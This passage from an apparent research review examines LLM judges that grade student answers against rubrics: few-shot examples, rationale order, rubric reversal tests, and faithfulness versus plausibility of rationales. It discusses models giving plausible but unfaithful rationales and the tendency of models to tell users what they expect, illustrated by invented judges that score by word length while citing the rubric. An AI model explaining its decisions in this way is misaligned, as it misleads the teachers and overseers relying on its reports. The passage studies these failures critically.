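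Their second test suggests that the benefit depends on the judge. It used invented chatbot conversations that a language model had written and labelled on six criteria. Removing the three examples from the prompt lowered exact agreement with the labels by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement by 2.1 points, but that judge did no better than chance with or without them. Each set-up ran only once, so differences this small could be noise.

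Examples also make the prompt longer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared adding examples with other ways of improving Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, as a judge. The model picked the better of two responses on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. With a plain prompt, its accuracy averaged 79.1% over the four categories. The table shows the average gain from each addition and the computation it needed, both relative to the plain prompt.

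| Addition | Gain in points | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven examples | 4.5 | 8.16 times |
| A rubric | 4.9 | 1.28 times |
| A reference answer from a stronger model | 6.2 | 1.42 times |
| Thinking mode | 10.5 | 1.82 times |

In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. This gave more than twice the gain of seven examples with less than a quarter of the computation. The examples took a lot of computation because each contained two full responses for the model to read. If the set of examples is fixed, a provider can reduce this computation by storing the processed examples and reusing them.

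The averages hide a difference between categories that matters for rubric marking. Thinking mode helped most in the reasoning category, where it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%, while seven examples added only 2 points. In the safety category, accuracy was 87.7% with thinking mode, 91.7% with seven examples and 95.3% with a rubric. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety verdicts depend on applying a detailed policy, which a rubric spells out. Marking the spoon question is arguably more like applying a policy than solving a mathematics problem. The study didn't test thinking mode and examples together, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning judge still benefits from examples.

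*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that uses a few graded "anchors" to calibrate its marking of short answers in school science. But the published prompts contain only the question, a reference answer, the scoring instructions and the student's answer, and the paper reports no comparison with and without anchors. Its results are therefore best read as those of a zero-shot judge. The judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, was 76% accurate when it marked answers as correct or incorrect and 57% accurate with five categories.

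### Whether the examples need rationales

In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o far more examples than most judges get, up to several hundred in a prompt. GPT-4o rated another model's solutions to school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when the researchers repeated the evaluation. Its ratings became more consistent as the researchers added examples with rationales, but their consistency hardly changed when the added examples had no rationales.

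The improvement could have come from either the rationales or the additional scores, because the examples without rationales had no scores either. They were just problems and solutions, followed by four complete examples to show the format. A proper test would keep the scores and remove only the explanations.

GPT-4o had also written the examples' rationales and scores itself, during earlier runs without examples. If it tended to overrate confident but wrong solutions, the examples would have shown the same bias. It could then give the same wrong score every time and count as perfectly consistent. The problems had known answers, but Song and colleagues didn't check whether the more consistent ratings were also more accurate.

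*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) varied the wording of an expert's rationales in few-shot prompts. For each of ten European Court of Human Rights cases, a lawyer and two computer methods separately picked out passages that might explain why the court had found a violation, which made 30 documents. A second legal expert judged whether the passages in each document supported that finding and whether they were sufficient to reach it. Three open models then made the same two judgments. Their prompts contained the second expert's assessments of four other documents, with either the expert's brief comments or a more formal, polished version of them.

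The study found no benefit from polishing the comments. Agreement with the expert, measured by kappa, was lower with the polished version in five of the six comparisons, though never by more than 0.10. Most of the 95% confidence intervals were more than 0.5 wide, too wide to show a difference between the two versions. The results also don't establish whether the examples were useful. On sufficiency, Gemma's kappa rose from −0.03 without examples to 0.20 with the brief comments, while Llama's fell from 0.40 to 0.30. There is no evidence yet that teachers would gain from rewriting short marking notes in formal prose.

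### Rationale before or after the score

A rationale can influence the score only if the judge writes it first, and the formulas for the two orders show why. If *C* is everything in the prompt, *s* is the score and *r* is the rationale, a judge that gives the score first produces its output with probability

$$P(s, r \mid C) = P(s \mid C)\; P(r \mid s, C)$$

For a judge that gives the rationale first, it is

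$$P(s, r \mid C) = P(r \mid C)\; P(s \mid r, C)$$

The probability of the score involves *r* only in the second formula, where mistakes in the rationale can therefore carry over into the score. The rationales in the graded examples are part of *C*, so they can affect the new score in either order.

Deng and colleagues' judge gave its score before its rationale. They replaced students' answers with the single word "solution", which deserves no credit. The judge usually rejected it but marked it correct 4.6% of the time and partially correct another 5%. On a question about the masses of liquids in two cups, the judge marked the word correct, then wrote that the student had explained that the masses were equal because the concentrations were the same. Deng and colleagues think the judge took this explanation from the reference answer. A judge that writes its rationale first could invent the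 same explanation and then give a higher score because of it.

The evidence on which order produces better scores is mixed. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge rated how well other models continued a text, and its ratings agreed more closely with people's when it gave the score first. Scoring first also saved computation, because the researchers needed only the scores and could stop the judge after about 10 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 150.

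Other studies support writing the explanation first. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation before the verdict, most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) suggests that reasoning first can also make a judge less sensitive to the order of the texts in difficult comparisons. Jayarao and colleagues' gains from thinking mode also support reasoning first. But these experiments compare some reasoning with none, so they don't test whether the same explanation works better before the score than after it.

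Song and colleagues tried both orders with GPT-4o and found nearly the same consistency between runs. The order could still affect how often the scores are right, since consistent scores can be wrong.

Even a rationale written before the score may not affect it. GUIDE's examples could encourage this, because the model wrote their rationales to fit scores it had already been given.

### Better scores and better rationales

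Chu and colleagues use rationales to improve scoring. They count a rationale as good if the judge scores other answers more accurately with it in the prompt, and they didn't evaluate the explanations that the judge writes for new answers. The accuracy gains with Autorubric and Qwen 3, and those with ALLURE, are also gains in scores or verdicts.

Song and colleagues had GPT-4o compare rationales it wrote with examples against rationales it wrote without them. It increasingly preferred those written with examples as the number of examples grew. They ran each comparison in both orders because GPT-4o favoured one position, but GPT-4o was still judging its own writing. The result suggests that many examples can make rationales more plausible, at least to GPT-4o. It doesn't show that they make rationales more faithful.

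Saha and colleagues had LLM judges copy out the passages in Wikipedia articles that were relevant to a search query, then compared these with the passages people had chosen. The judges had seen six examples with human-highlighted passages, but their choices still often differed from the human ones, especially when the relevant part was a short passage in a long article or was scattered across several places.

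Even a perfect match wouldn't have shown that the judges relied on those passages. Saha and colleagues used a separate prompt, without examples, to ask whether each article was relevant, so the output with the verdict didn't include the passages. Choosing examples carefully can improve a judge's scores, sometimes by more than 10 points. The only reported gain in rationales is that GPT-4o preferred its own, and none of these studies tested whether better examples make rationales more faithful.

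## Agreement, rubric adherence, faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers assess a judge by the agreement and rubric adherence of its scores and by the faithfulness and plausibility of its rationales. It is easy to mistake evidence of one of these properties for evidence of another.

### What each property compares

*Agreement* is how closely the judge's scores match human scores on a particular set of answers. It doesn't include agreement between LLM judges. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubric made the judges agree more with one another but not with people.

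*Rubric adherence* means that the score depends on what the rubric names and on nothing else. To make this exact, split an answer into *c*, the content that the rubric refers to, and *u*, everything else, such as length, spelling and tone. With the rest of the prompt fixed, a judge adheres fully if

$$P(s \mid c, u) = P(s \mid c, u') \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } u'$$

and if changes in *c* move the score *s* as the level descriptions require. The second condition is necessary because a judge that gives every answer a 0 satisfies the equation without using the rubric at all. In real answers the split is rarely clean, since a longer answer often contains more physics too.

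The terms *faithful* and *plausible* come from research on explaining models' decisions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process and plausible if it convinces people. For an LLM judge, a faithful rationale reports what determined the score, and a plausible one persuades a reader that the answer deserves that score. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. If a court uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the court will take it for the model's reasoning.

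They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so a critic can always find a case where the two differ. For the spoon judge, it is more useful to ask how often, and for which answers, the rationale states what determined the score. Rubric adherence is also a matter of degree. A judge might score clear answers on heat flow and use length only when an answer falls between a 1 and a 2.

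### Four spoon judges

These four invented judges score criterion B, heat flow:

- The *hidden-length judge* follows the earlier length rule (a 2 above 50 words, otherwise a 0). Its rationales always discuss heat flow.
- The *stated-length judge* gives the same scores but writes, for instance, "The answer has 91 words, so 2."
- The *wrong-quote judge* scores by heat flow exactly as the rubric requires, but its rationales quote something irrelevant, such as "The student says that wooden spoons are better for soup, so 2."
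- The *lucky-length judge* is the hidden-length judge in a class where all the good answers are long and all the bad ones are short.

The other three judges mark a class in which length and quality are unrelated, and the teacher there follows the rubric.

| Judge | Agreement | Adherent | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-length | Low | No | No | Yes, if the reader sees only the rationale |
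| Stated-length | Low | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong-quote | High | Yes | No | No |
| Lucky-length | High | No | No | Yes |

The stated-length judge shows that a faithful rationale can come with a bad score. The teacher may well believe that the judge counted words, but that won't persuade her that the answer deserves a 2. The hidden-length judge's rationale is plausible but not faithful, and its score lacks both agreement and rubric adherence. The wrong-quote judge's score has both, but its rationale is neither faithful nor plausible. The lucky-length judge shows that agreement doesn't guarantee rubric adherence.

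Adherence doesn't guarantee agreement either, because the human raters might not follow the rubric. If a tired teacher scores long answers too generously, a judge that follows the rubric perfectly will disagree with her. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) notes that most essay-scoring studies use human ratings as the benchmark. Such studies would count those disagreements as the judge's errors.

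### How much agreement length alone can produce

Suppose 10 of 20 answers earn a 2 and the other 10 earn a 0. If the good answers are exactly the long ones, the length rule gets every score right and its kappa is 1. If 8 of the good answers and 2 of the bad ones are long, it still gets 16 right, for a kappa of 0.6. Sun and colleagues' physics annotators reached only about 0.7 with each other. If half of each group is long, kappa falls to 0, although the judge still applies the same rule.

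Human scores can also be closely related to length in real essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that human scores correlate with word count at 0.71 in the ASAP 2.0 essay collection and 0.18 in the ELLIPSE collection. A program that only counted words would therefore achieve the same correlations with the human graders.

Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative of the judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested, gave scores that correlated with essay length at only 0.47 on ASAP 2.0. The study concludes that the model follows the rubric's content more strictly than people do. This is possible, but scoring partly at random would also weaken the correlation with length. The human graders may also have been right to score longer essays higher if those essays developed their arguments further.

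Researchers can test adherence more directly by changing the rubric, or by changing a cue while keeping the content fixed. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) changes the rubric by reversing the numbers of the score levels. Real judges don't always behave like the length judges here. When *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) padded answers with meaningless text, the LLM scoring system it tested was robust to the extra length.

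The human scores may also come from a different rubric than the judge's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found this problem in studies that use SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The SummEval annotators were given a definition of fluency. Of three papers that tested LLM judges against their ratings, one wrote its own definition, one gave none, and one used the original but confused a lack of fluency with "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. When the annotators worked from a different definition, high agreement doesn't show that the judge followed the one in its prompt.

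### From the rubric's words to the rubric's use

People who read a judge's rationales often reason like this:

1. The rationale names the rubric's criteria.
2. A rationale states the reasons for the score.
3. So the score followed the criteria.

A reader can confirm the first premise by comparing the rationale with the rubric. The second is an assumption about how the judge works, and the argument holds only if the rationale states *all* the reasons for the score. Otherwise the score might depend partly on heat flow and partly on length. The judge must also apply the criteria correctly. Deng and colleagues' judge named the right concept but gave credit to the one-word answer "solution".

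The second premise fails for the hidden-length and lucky-length judges, whose rationales name the criterion but not what determined the score. The lucky-length judge is harder to catch because its scores are right, which makes its rationales look accurate. For the stated-length judge, the second premise holds but the first fails, so a reader can tell from its rationales that something is wrong.

Both premises are false for the wrong-quote judge, but the conclusion is true. A developer who rejected this judge because of its odd rationales would be rejecting a judge that scores perfectly.

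*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt the second premise for language models, though the premise seems natural because people can often say why they gave a mark. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can change the decision being explained. Models also tend to agree with their users, so they may produce the explanation their users expect. This is an opinion paper. It gives grounds for testing faithfulness but doesn't show that most rationales are unfaithful. The premise did fail, however, in Turpin and colleagues' few-shot experiment with multiple-choice questions.

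Studies of LLM judges have often not tested whether the judges' rationales are faithful. Chehbouni and colleagues discuss four studies, from 2023 and 2024, as evidence that writing a rationale can bring a judge's scores closer to human ones. None of the four tested faithfulness. Some didn't evaluate the rationales at all, and others looked at properties such as coherence or consistency.

Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that this work mainly establishes *face validity*, the measurement-theory term for results that look plausible. Matching human scores is evidence of *convergent validity*, which means that a measure correlates with another measure of the same thing. Neither kind of validity shows what produced the scores. They reviewed the literature informally and don't claim to have covered all of it, so their review can't show how common this gap is.

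### How reviewers rate rationales

When people rate whether a rationale is faithful, they are measuring its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing a model's explanations with ones that people wrote also measures plausibility, because a person's reasons for a score may differ from the model's.

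In *DramaGrow*, Zhang and Su (2026) used both methods on a judge of Chinese five-episode dramas written by language models. The judge, GLM-5.2, scored two versions separately, and the higher score counted as its preference. They tested it with three prompts: one without a rubric, one with a prose rubric, and one with a structured rubric that listed the same criteria in separate fields and required the judge to give the location of its evidence. Zhang and Su mention no graded examples, so their results concern zero-shot judges.

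To measure plausibility, Zhang and Su took 32 pairs on which an earlier panel of five people had disagreed. Five new reviewers decided whether each rationale was reasonable and whether the evidence supported it. They then saw the five reasons the panel members had given for each pair and marked which ones the rationale covered. An answer counted as "yes" only if at least three of the five reviewers said yes. Zhang and Su measured accuracy separately, on 114 pairs for which at least four panel members had preferred the same version.

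| Result | No rubric | Rubric in prose | Structured rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable rationales, out of 32 | 17 | 25 | 30 |
| Rationales with supporting evidence, out of 32 | 16 | 25 | 29 |
| Human reasons covered, out of 160 | 25 | 59 | 104 |
| Accuracy of the preferences | 55.3% | 55.8% | 53.8% |

The structured rubric made the rationales far more plausible but didn't measurably improve accuracy. The accuracy figures are low partly because near-equal scores counted as ties, and ties counted as errors. When only exactly equal scores counted as ties, accuracy was about 72% with either rubric. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the structured rubric could have raised accuracy by almost 10 points over no rubric.

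Plausibility and accuracy were measured on different pairs, so the table doesn't show that convincing rationales accompanied wrong verdicts. The 32 disputed pairs had no agreed right verdict. The more plausible outputs were also much longer, with a median of about 3,430 tokens for the structured rubric and 1,220 without a rubric, and quoted 16 pieces of evidence instead of 3. The reviewers may have found them more useful because they contained more, or may themselves have treated length as a sign of quality.

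Ratings also depend on who gives them. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that technical language might impress a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. In DramaGrow, however, the three reviewers with professional drama experience called the structured-rubric rationales reasonable more often than the other two did (93% vs. 77%). But they were stricter when judging which human reasons the rationales covered. With only five reviewers, these could just be differences between individuals.

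*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) compared language models' ratings of explanations with the explanations' fidelity, a property close to faithfulness. Three models read explanations of why a request had been denied and rated whether the reasons were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5 out of 5, but these ratings barely tracked fidelity. The AUROC, which is the chance that a high-fidelity explanation gets a higher rating than a low-fidelity one, was 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing.

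One rater did much better, with an AUROC of 0.96, when asked more specifically whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would reverse the denial. The raters were models, so people might do better or worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that efforts to make explanations more plausible may make them less faithful.

### What a teacher learns by checking a rationale

A teacher could reply that she doesn't need to know what determined the score, because the rationale helps her check it. Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer, and that its faithfulness is "largely irrelevant". For example, if a model highlights a path through a maze, a person can quickly check that the path works, however the model found it.

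Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments on people working with AI advice. In five, the explanation made the answer easy to verify, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed this. Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known, so the pattern supports their theory less strongly than a new experiment would.

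Their argument works well for some spoon scores. Suppose the hidden-length judge gives a long answer a 2 and quotes the sentence "metal takes heat out of your hand faster than wood". The teacher can find the sentence in the answer, compare it with the rubric and confirm the 2, even though the score came from the word count. A score of 0 is harder to confirm. No quotation can prove that the answer never mentions heat leaving the hand, so the teacher has to read the whole answer.

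She should also mark the answer herself before reading the rationale. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions. The ratings shifted when people saw a model's arguments for or against an answer.

Even a careful check of one score shows only that this one is right. If the teacher confirms thirty scores, she has measured agreement on those thirty answers, but she still doesn't know whether the judge will score correctly in a class that writes long, wrong answers. Fok and Weld exclude such questions from their claim, which covers individual decisions, not audits of whether a model's reasoning will generalize.

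Rationales can help teachers find mistakes without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system reached those answers.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also want people to treat explanations as arguments to assess, but they insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They disagree with Fok and Weld less than it seems, because confirming a score is different from acting on the reason given for it. For example, the 25-word answer earned a 1 because it didn't compare metal with wood. The hidden-length judge gives it a 0, with a rationale that correctly cites the missing comparison. If the student adds the comparison but still uses only 25 words, the answer deserves a 2, but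 the judge gives it another 0.

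## Changing the rubric to see whether the score follows

If a judge's score depends on the rubric, editing the rubric should change the score predictably. A tester keeps the student's answer fixed, edits the rubric to require a particular new score, and checks whether the judge gives that score.

Take the 25-word spoon answer that compares metal with wood and earns a 2 on criterion B, heat flow.

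| Edit to criterion B | Score the answer should now get |
|---|---|
| Reword the levels without changing their meaning | 2 |
| Reverse the numbers, so that 0 is the best level and 2 the worst | 0 |
| Exchange the descriptions of levels 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Delete the level descriptions | Not determined |

Deleting text from the rubric is the weakest of these tests, because a judge that still gives a 2 may not have been using the level descriptions before, or may have correctly inferred what the teacher wanted without them.

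None of the studies that tried such edits appears to have given its judges graded examples, so applying their results to few-shot judges is an inference.

### Reversing the scale

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reverses the numbers and leaves the criteria alone, so "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent". To make the two sets of scores comparable, the researchers convert each reversed score *s*ʳ back to the normal scale:

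$$\tilde{s} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s^{r}$$

On a five-point scale, subtracting a reversed-rubric score from 6 converts it to the normal scale. A judge that finds a summary excellent should write 5 under the normal rubric and 1 under the reversed one, and the two scores match after conversion because 6 − 1 = 5.

The share of texts with matching scores isn't enough to evaluate a judge, because its scores can also change when nothing in the prompt does. This happens even at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word. The researchers therefore ran the normal prompt a second time. The share of scores that stayed the same is the judge's *repeat-run baseline*. The *deficit* is the agreement lost through the reversal beyond this ordinary variation:

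$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

The study calls the property it tests "semantic faithfulness". But it concerns scores, not rationales, so it is a part of rubric adherence.

### Two judges with the same raw agreement

One of the study's five benchmarks was SummEval, where the judges scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance and consistency with the article. Here are the results for five of the seven judges.

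| Judge | Agreement after reversal | Repeat-run baseline | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.027 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.077 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.901 | 0.249 |

Reversing the scale changed about 18% of gpt-5.4's scores and 19% of Gemma's. Rerunning the same prompt changed 14% of gpt-5.4's scores but only 2% of Gemma's, so the reversal itself accounts for far more of Gemma's changes, and Gemma's deficit is four times as large. Among all seven judges, Gemma has the second-highest raw agreement and the second-largest deficit.

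A judge with a small deficit can still be unreliable. A teacher who used gpt-5.4 would see about one score in seven change for no reason.

Across the seven judges and five benchmarks, the deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 0.02 in 30. The researchers chose 0.02 as a guide to practical importance, not statistical significance, but 25 of the 30 also had 95% confidence intervals entirely above zero. The largest deficit was Gemma's 0.333 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers with a ten-point scale. Exact matches are harder with ten levels than with SummEval's five, so the figures from the two benchmarks aren't comparable. Larger models didn't necessarily do better. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

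### Whether a misread scale means neglected criteria

If a rubric reverses the scale so that 1 is best, a judge may assess coherence well and still give a coherent text a 5, because 5 is the best score on most of the scales in its training data. The score would be wrong under the rubric, but the judge wouldn't have neglected the criterion. A German teacher, used to 1 as the best grade, might make the same mistake when marking abroad on a scale where 5 is best, even after reading every essay carefully.

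Random confusion explains little of the effect, at least for gpt-4o-mini. The researchers ran both its normal and reversed SummEval prompts twice. The judge repeated 90.2% of its scores with the normal scale and 86.6% with the reversed one, but only 65.0% matched across the two scales. Reversing the scale made the judge slightly less consistent, but mostly it led to different scores that the judge then repeated, which a steady habit would also do.

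The deficits also vary between criteria, which a simple misreading of the scale wouldn't explain. For six of the seven judges, the smallest SummEval deficit was for consistency, which a judge can check against the article, and the largest was for coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that judges depend more on the numbers when a criterion gives them less to check. But the seventh judge, gpt-5.4, had its largest deficit on consistency, and on another benchmark, safety was among the most affected qualities even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

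The deficit counts only exact matches, so it treats a change from 5 to 4 the same as a change from 5 to 1. The size of the change would be more informative, because a judge that fails to apply the reversal turns a 5 into a 1 after conversion, while a judge whose assessment of the text shifts slightly turns a 5 into a 4.

The exact wording of the reversed prompts also matters, but the paper prints only the normal versions. The normal SummEval prompt tells the judge to assign "5 (top score)" only when it can hardly find a flaw. The paper says the reversed prompts differ only in the score scale. The test is fair if the researchers also adapted that instruction. Otherwise, the reversed prompt contradicted itself, which would explain some of the deficit.

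Passing the test is also weak evidence of adherence. A judge that gives every summary a 3 has a deficit of zero, because 3 converts to 3. So does a judge that puts every answer over 50 words at the best level and then looks up the number for that level. Scale reversal can reveal that a score depends on the numbers in the rubric, but not that it depends on length.

A few-shot judge's examples also contain scores, so anyone who reverses the rubric must convert those scores too, or the examples will contradict it. Correctly converted examples might reduce the deficit by showing the judge how the unusual scale works. Leaving the scores unconverted would instead test whether the judge follows the rubric or the examples when they conflict.

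### Averaging the two directions

As a remedy, the researchers averaged the normal score and the converted one. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, this raised Kendall's rank correlation with those ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, by 0.003 to 0.040. Gemma's correlation on SummEval, for example, rose from 0.394 to 0.408. The exception was gpt-5.4 on SummEval, where the correlation fell by 0.002.

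However, this compares two runs with one, and averaging any two runs reduces noise. The researchers therefore also compared the methods using two runs each, for four open models on all five benchmarks. Mixing the directions did not clearly beat both the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs in any of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On RewardBench, mixing raised Gemma's accuracy by 2.8 points over two normal runs but only 0.2 points over two reversed runs, so the gain apparently came from using the reversed scale rather than from combining opposite errors. On SummEval, Gemma agreed with people slightly less when the directions were mixed than when both runs were normal.

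Averaging means a developer doesn't have to choose a direction arbitrarily, but the biases cancel completely only if they are equally large and opposite. A teacher who can run the judge twice per answer may do just as well by using the ordinary prompt both times.

### Taking the criteria out

In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the rubric. They collected eight datasets in which people had rated texts on 34 criteria in total, and tested the judges with three prompts. The generic prompt contained only a request to rate the quality of the response, the second also named the criterion, and the full prompt also defined it and described each score. The table shows the correlation with human ratings for three of the judges.

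| Judge | Generic prompt | Name of the criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

The name helped GPT-4 Turbo, but the definition and level descriptions added almost nothing. The smaller Llama model gained from both, while Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the name alone.

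GPT-4 Turbo may have ignored the descriptions, or it may have learned what "fluency" means in training and would have given similar scores without them. The results by dataset offer some support for the second explanation. Averaged over the judges, using the full rubric instead of the name alone raised the correlation by 0.007 on SummEval, whose criteria are common in research on summaries, and by 0.056 and 0.067 on two collections of stories. One of these collections has more unusual criteria, such as surprise, where the name is less of a guide to what the raters had in mind.

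Lin's exam judges may have managed without the criteria for a similar reason, since the official answer showed much of what the criteria required.

Murugadoss and colleagues also tried *perplexity*, which involves no rubric. It measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and it tends to be low for fluent, conventional writing. For Mistral, a small open model, perplexity tracked the human ratings about as well as the model's scores with the full rubric did (0.324 and 0.311). A judge could therefore reach its usual level of agreement by giving higher scores to text that resembles its training data. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of a detailed rubric.

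### Predicting the verdict without the answer

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) instead kept the rubric and removed the answer. Their main data came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which clinicians had written yes-or-no criteria. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, judged whether the responses of four other models met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion alone.

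The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the criteria the judge accepted and its accuracy on those the judge rejected, so always predicting the more common verdict would score 0.50. The exact values may be unreliable, because all 20 cross-validation averages in the published table equal the results on separate test data to three decimals, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But other classifiers also predicted the verdicts better than chance, as did one trained on criteria for research reports.

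Bagaria and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording of a rubric may influence the verdict whatever the response says. But it could also happen because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose a teacher adds two criteria to the spoon rubric, "mentions a spoon" and "explains how electrons carry heat through metal". Almost every student would meet the first and almost none the second, so anyone could predict most of the marks without reading an answer, even if the teacher marked perfectly.

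The effect can be large enough to explain the whole result. If students meet the easy half of the criteria 90% of the time and the hard half 10% of the time, a classifier that recognizes the easy ones will predict 90% of a flawless judge's verdicts. The judge in this study rejected longer criteria more often, as well as those with words such as "not" and "fail". Longer criteria often demand more, so a flawless judge might also reject them more often. If the same classifier, trained on human verdicts, predicted those equally well, there would be no reason to suspect the judge, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

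### Reversing the response or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues tried to exclude the innocent explanation with two experiments that compare verdicts within a pair, so that differences in difficulty between criteria can't matter. In one, they kept the criterion fixed and had another small model, Mistral-7B, write a response that met it and a response that violated it. The judge should accept only the response that meets the criterion. These were its verdicts on 493 pairs:

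| Verdicts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Accepted only the response written to meet the criterion | 37.7% |
| Accepted only the response written to violate it | 17.8% |
| Accepted both | 21.7% |
| Rejected both | 22.7% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each response would produce each outcome 25% of the time, so this one did only moderately better than chance. Some of the errors may have occurred because Mistral failed to write a response that met a demanding medical criterion. The researchers inspected the pairs but acknowledge that mistakes in the responses may have contributed.

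The result shows that the judge often failed to detect whether a response met a criterion. It doesn't show that the judge relied on the criterion's wording instead, since a judge that lacked the necessary medical knowledge would make the same errors.

In the other experiment, which is closer to the spoon table, the researchers kept the response fixed and had Mistral reverse the meaning of the criterion. They expected every verdict to flip, but only 16.8% flipped for responses by Google's Gemma and 32.2% for responses by Llama.

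These figures probably overstate the problem because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. The opposite of "says that heat passes from the hand into the spoon" might be "says that heat passes from the spoon into the hand". The answer "metal is a cold material" says neither, so a careful judge would reject it under both criteria. The verdict would have to flip only if the opposite were a strict negation, "does *not* say that heat passes from the hand into the spoon".

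In nearly all the unchanged verdicts, the judge rejected the response under both criteria. This happened in 82.4% of the pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama. The judge accepted the response under both criteria in only 0.8% and 3.1% of the pairs, respectively, and these are the cases that clearly contradict the reversal. The number of double rejections that were mistakes depends on how often Mistral wrote a negation of the criterion rather than an opposite.

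A teacher who wants to run this test should therefore write strict negations and start with answers that clearly meet the original criterion. The experiment is also worth repeating with a stronger judge, since a model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards.

### Several criteria in one prompt

A judge can also be given the right rubric but apply the wrong criterion from it. Rao and Callison-Burch use separate prompts to prevent such halo effects, but these prompts don't always bring a judge's verdicts closer to human ones.

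In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve zero-shot LLM judges then made the same comparisons, either on all five criteria at once or with a separate prompt for each. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with the human verdicts using macro-F1, which weights the three possible verdicts (first response, second response or tie) equally, however often each occurs.

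Without rationales, using separate prompts instead of a joint one lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points on average. When the judges wrote a rationale before each verdict, the drop was 3.0 points, and every judge did worse. Separate prompts made the rationales about twice as long, but the rationales supported the human verdicts slightly less often.

This is evidence about agreement, so it doesn't rule out a halo effect. The human annotator preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another in only 10% of the comparisons, so a judge that carried its overall impression over to every criterion would rarely contradict people outright. It would more often pick a winner where people saw a tie, and the judges chose ties far less often than people did. On safety, people called 94.6% of the comparisons a tie, but in Yoruba three of the judges almost always named a winner and agreed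 with the human verdict only 6% of the time. That may be a halo effect or just a reluctance to call a tie. To help distinguish the two, one could compare how strongly the verdicts on different criteria correlate when a single prompt covers all the criteria and when each criterion has its own prompt.

Mikhailov and colleagues also showed that a judge can argue consistently for a verdict that people reject. Annotators read rationales without seeing the responses and said which verdict each one supported. When the judge had disagreed with the original human verdict, the annotators inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human verdict from 2%. Each comparison had one original annotator, so some of these disagreements may be reasonable. Still, a teacher who checks only that the rationale matches the score would miss nearly all of these disagreements.

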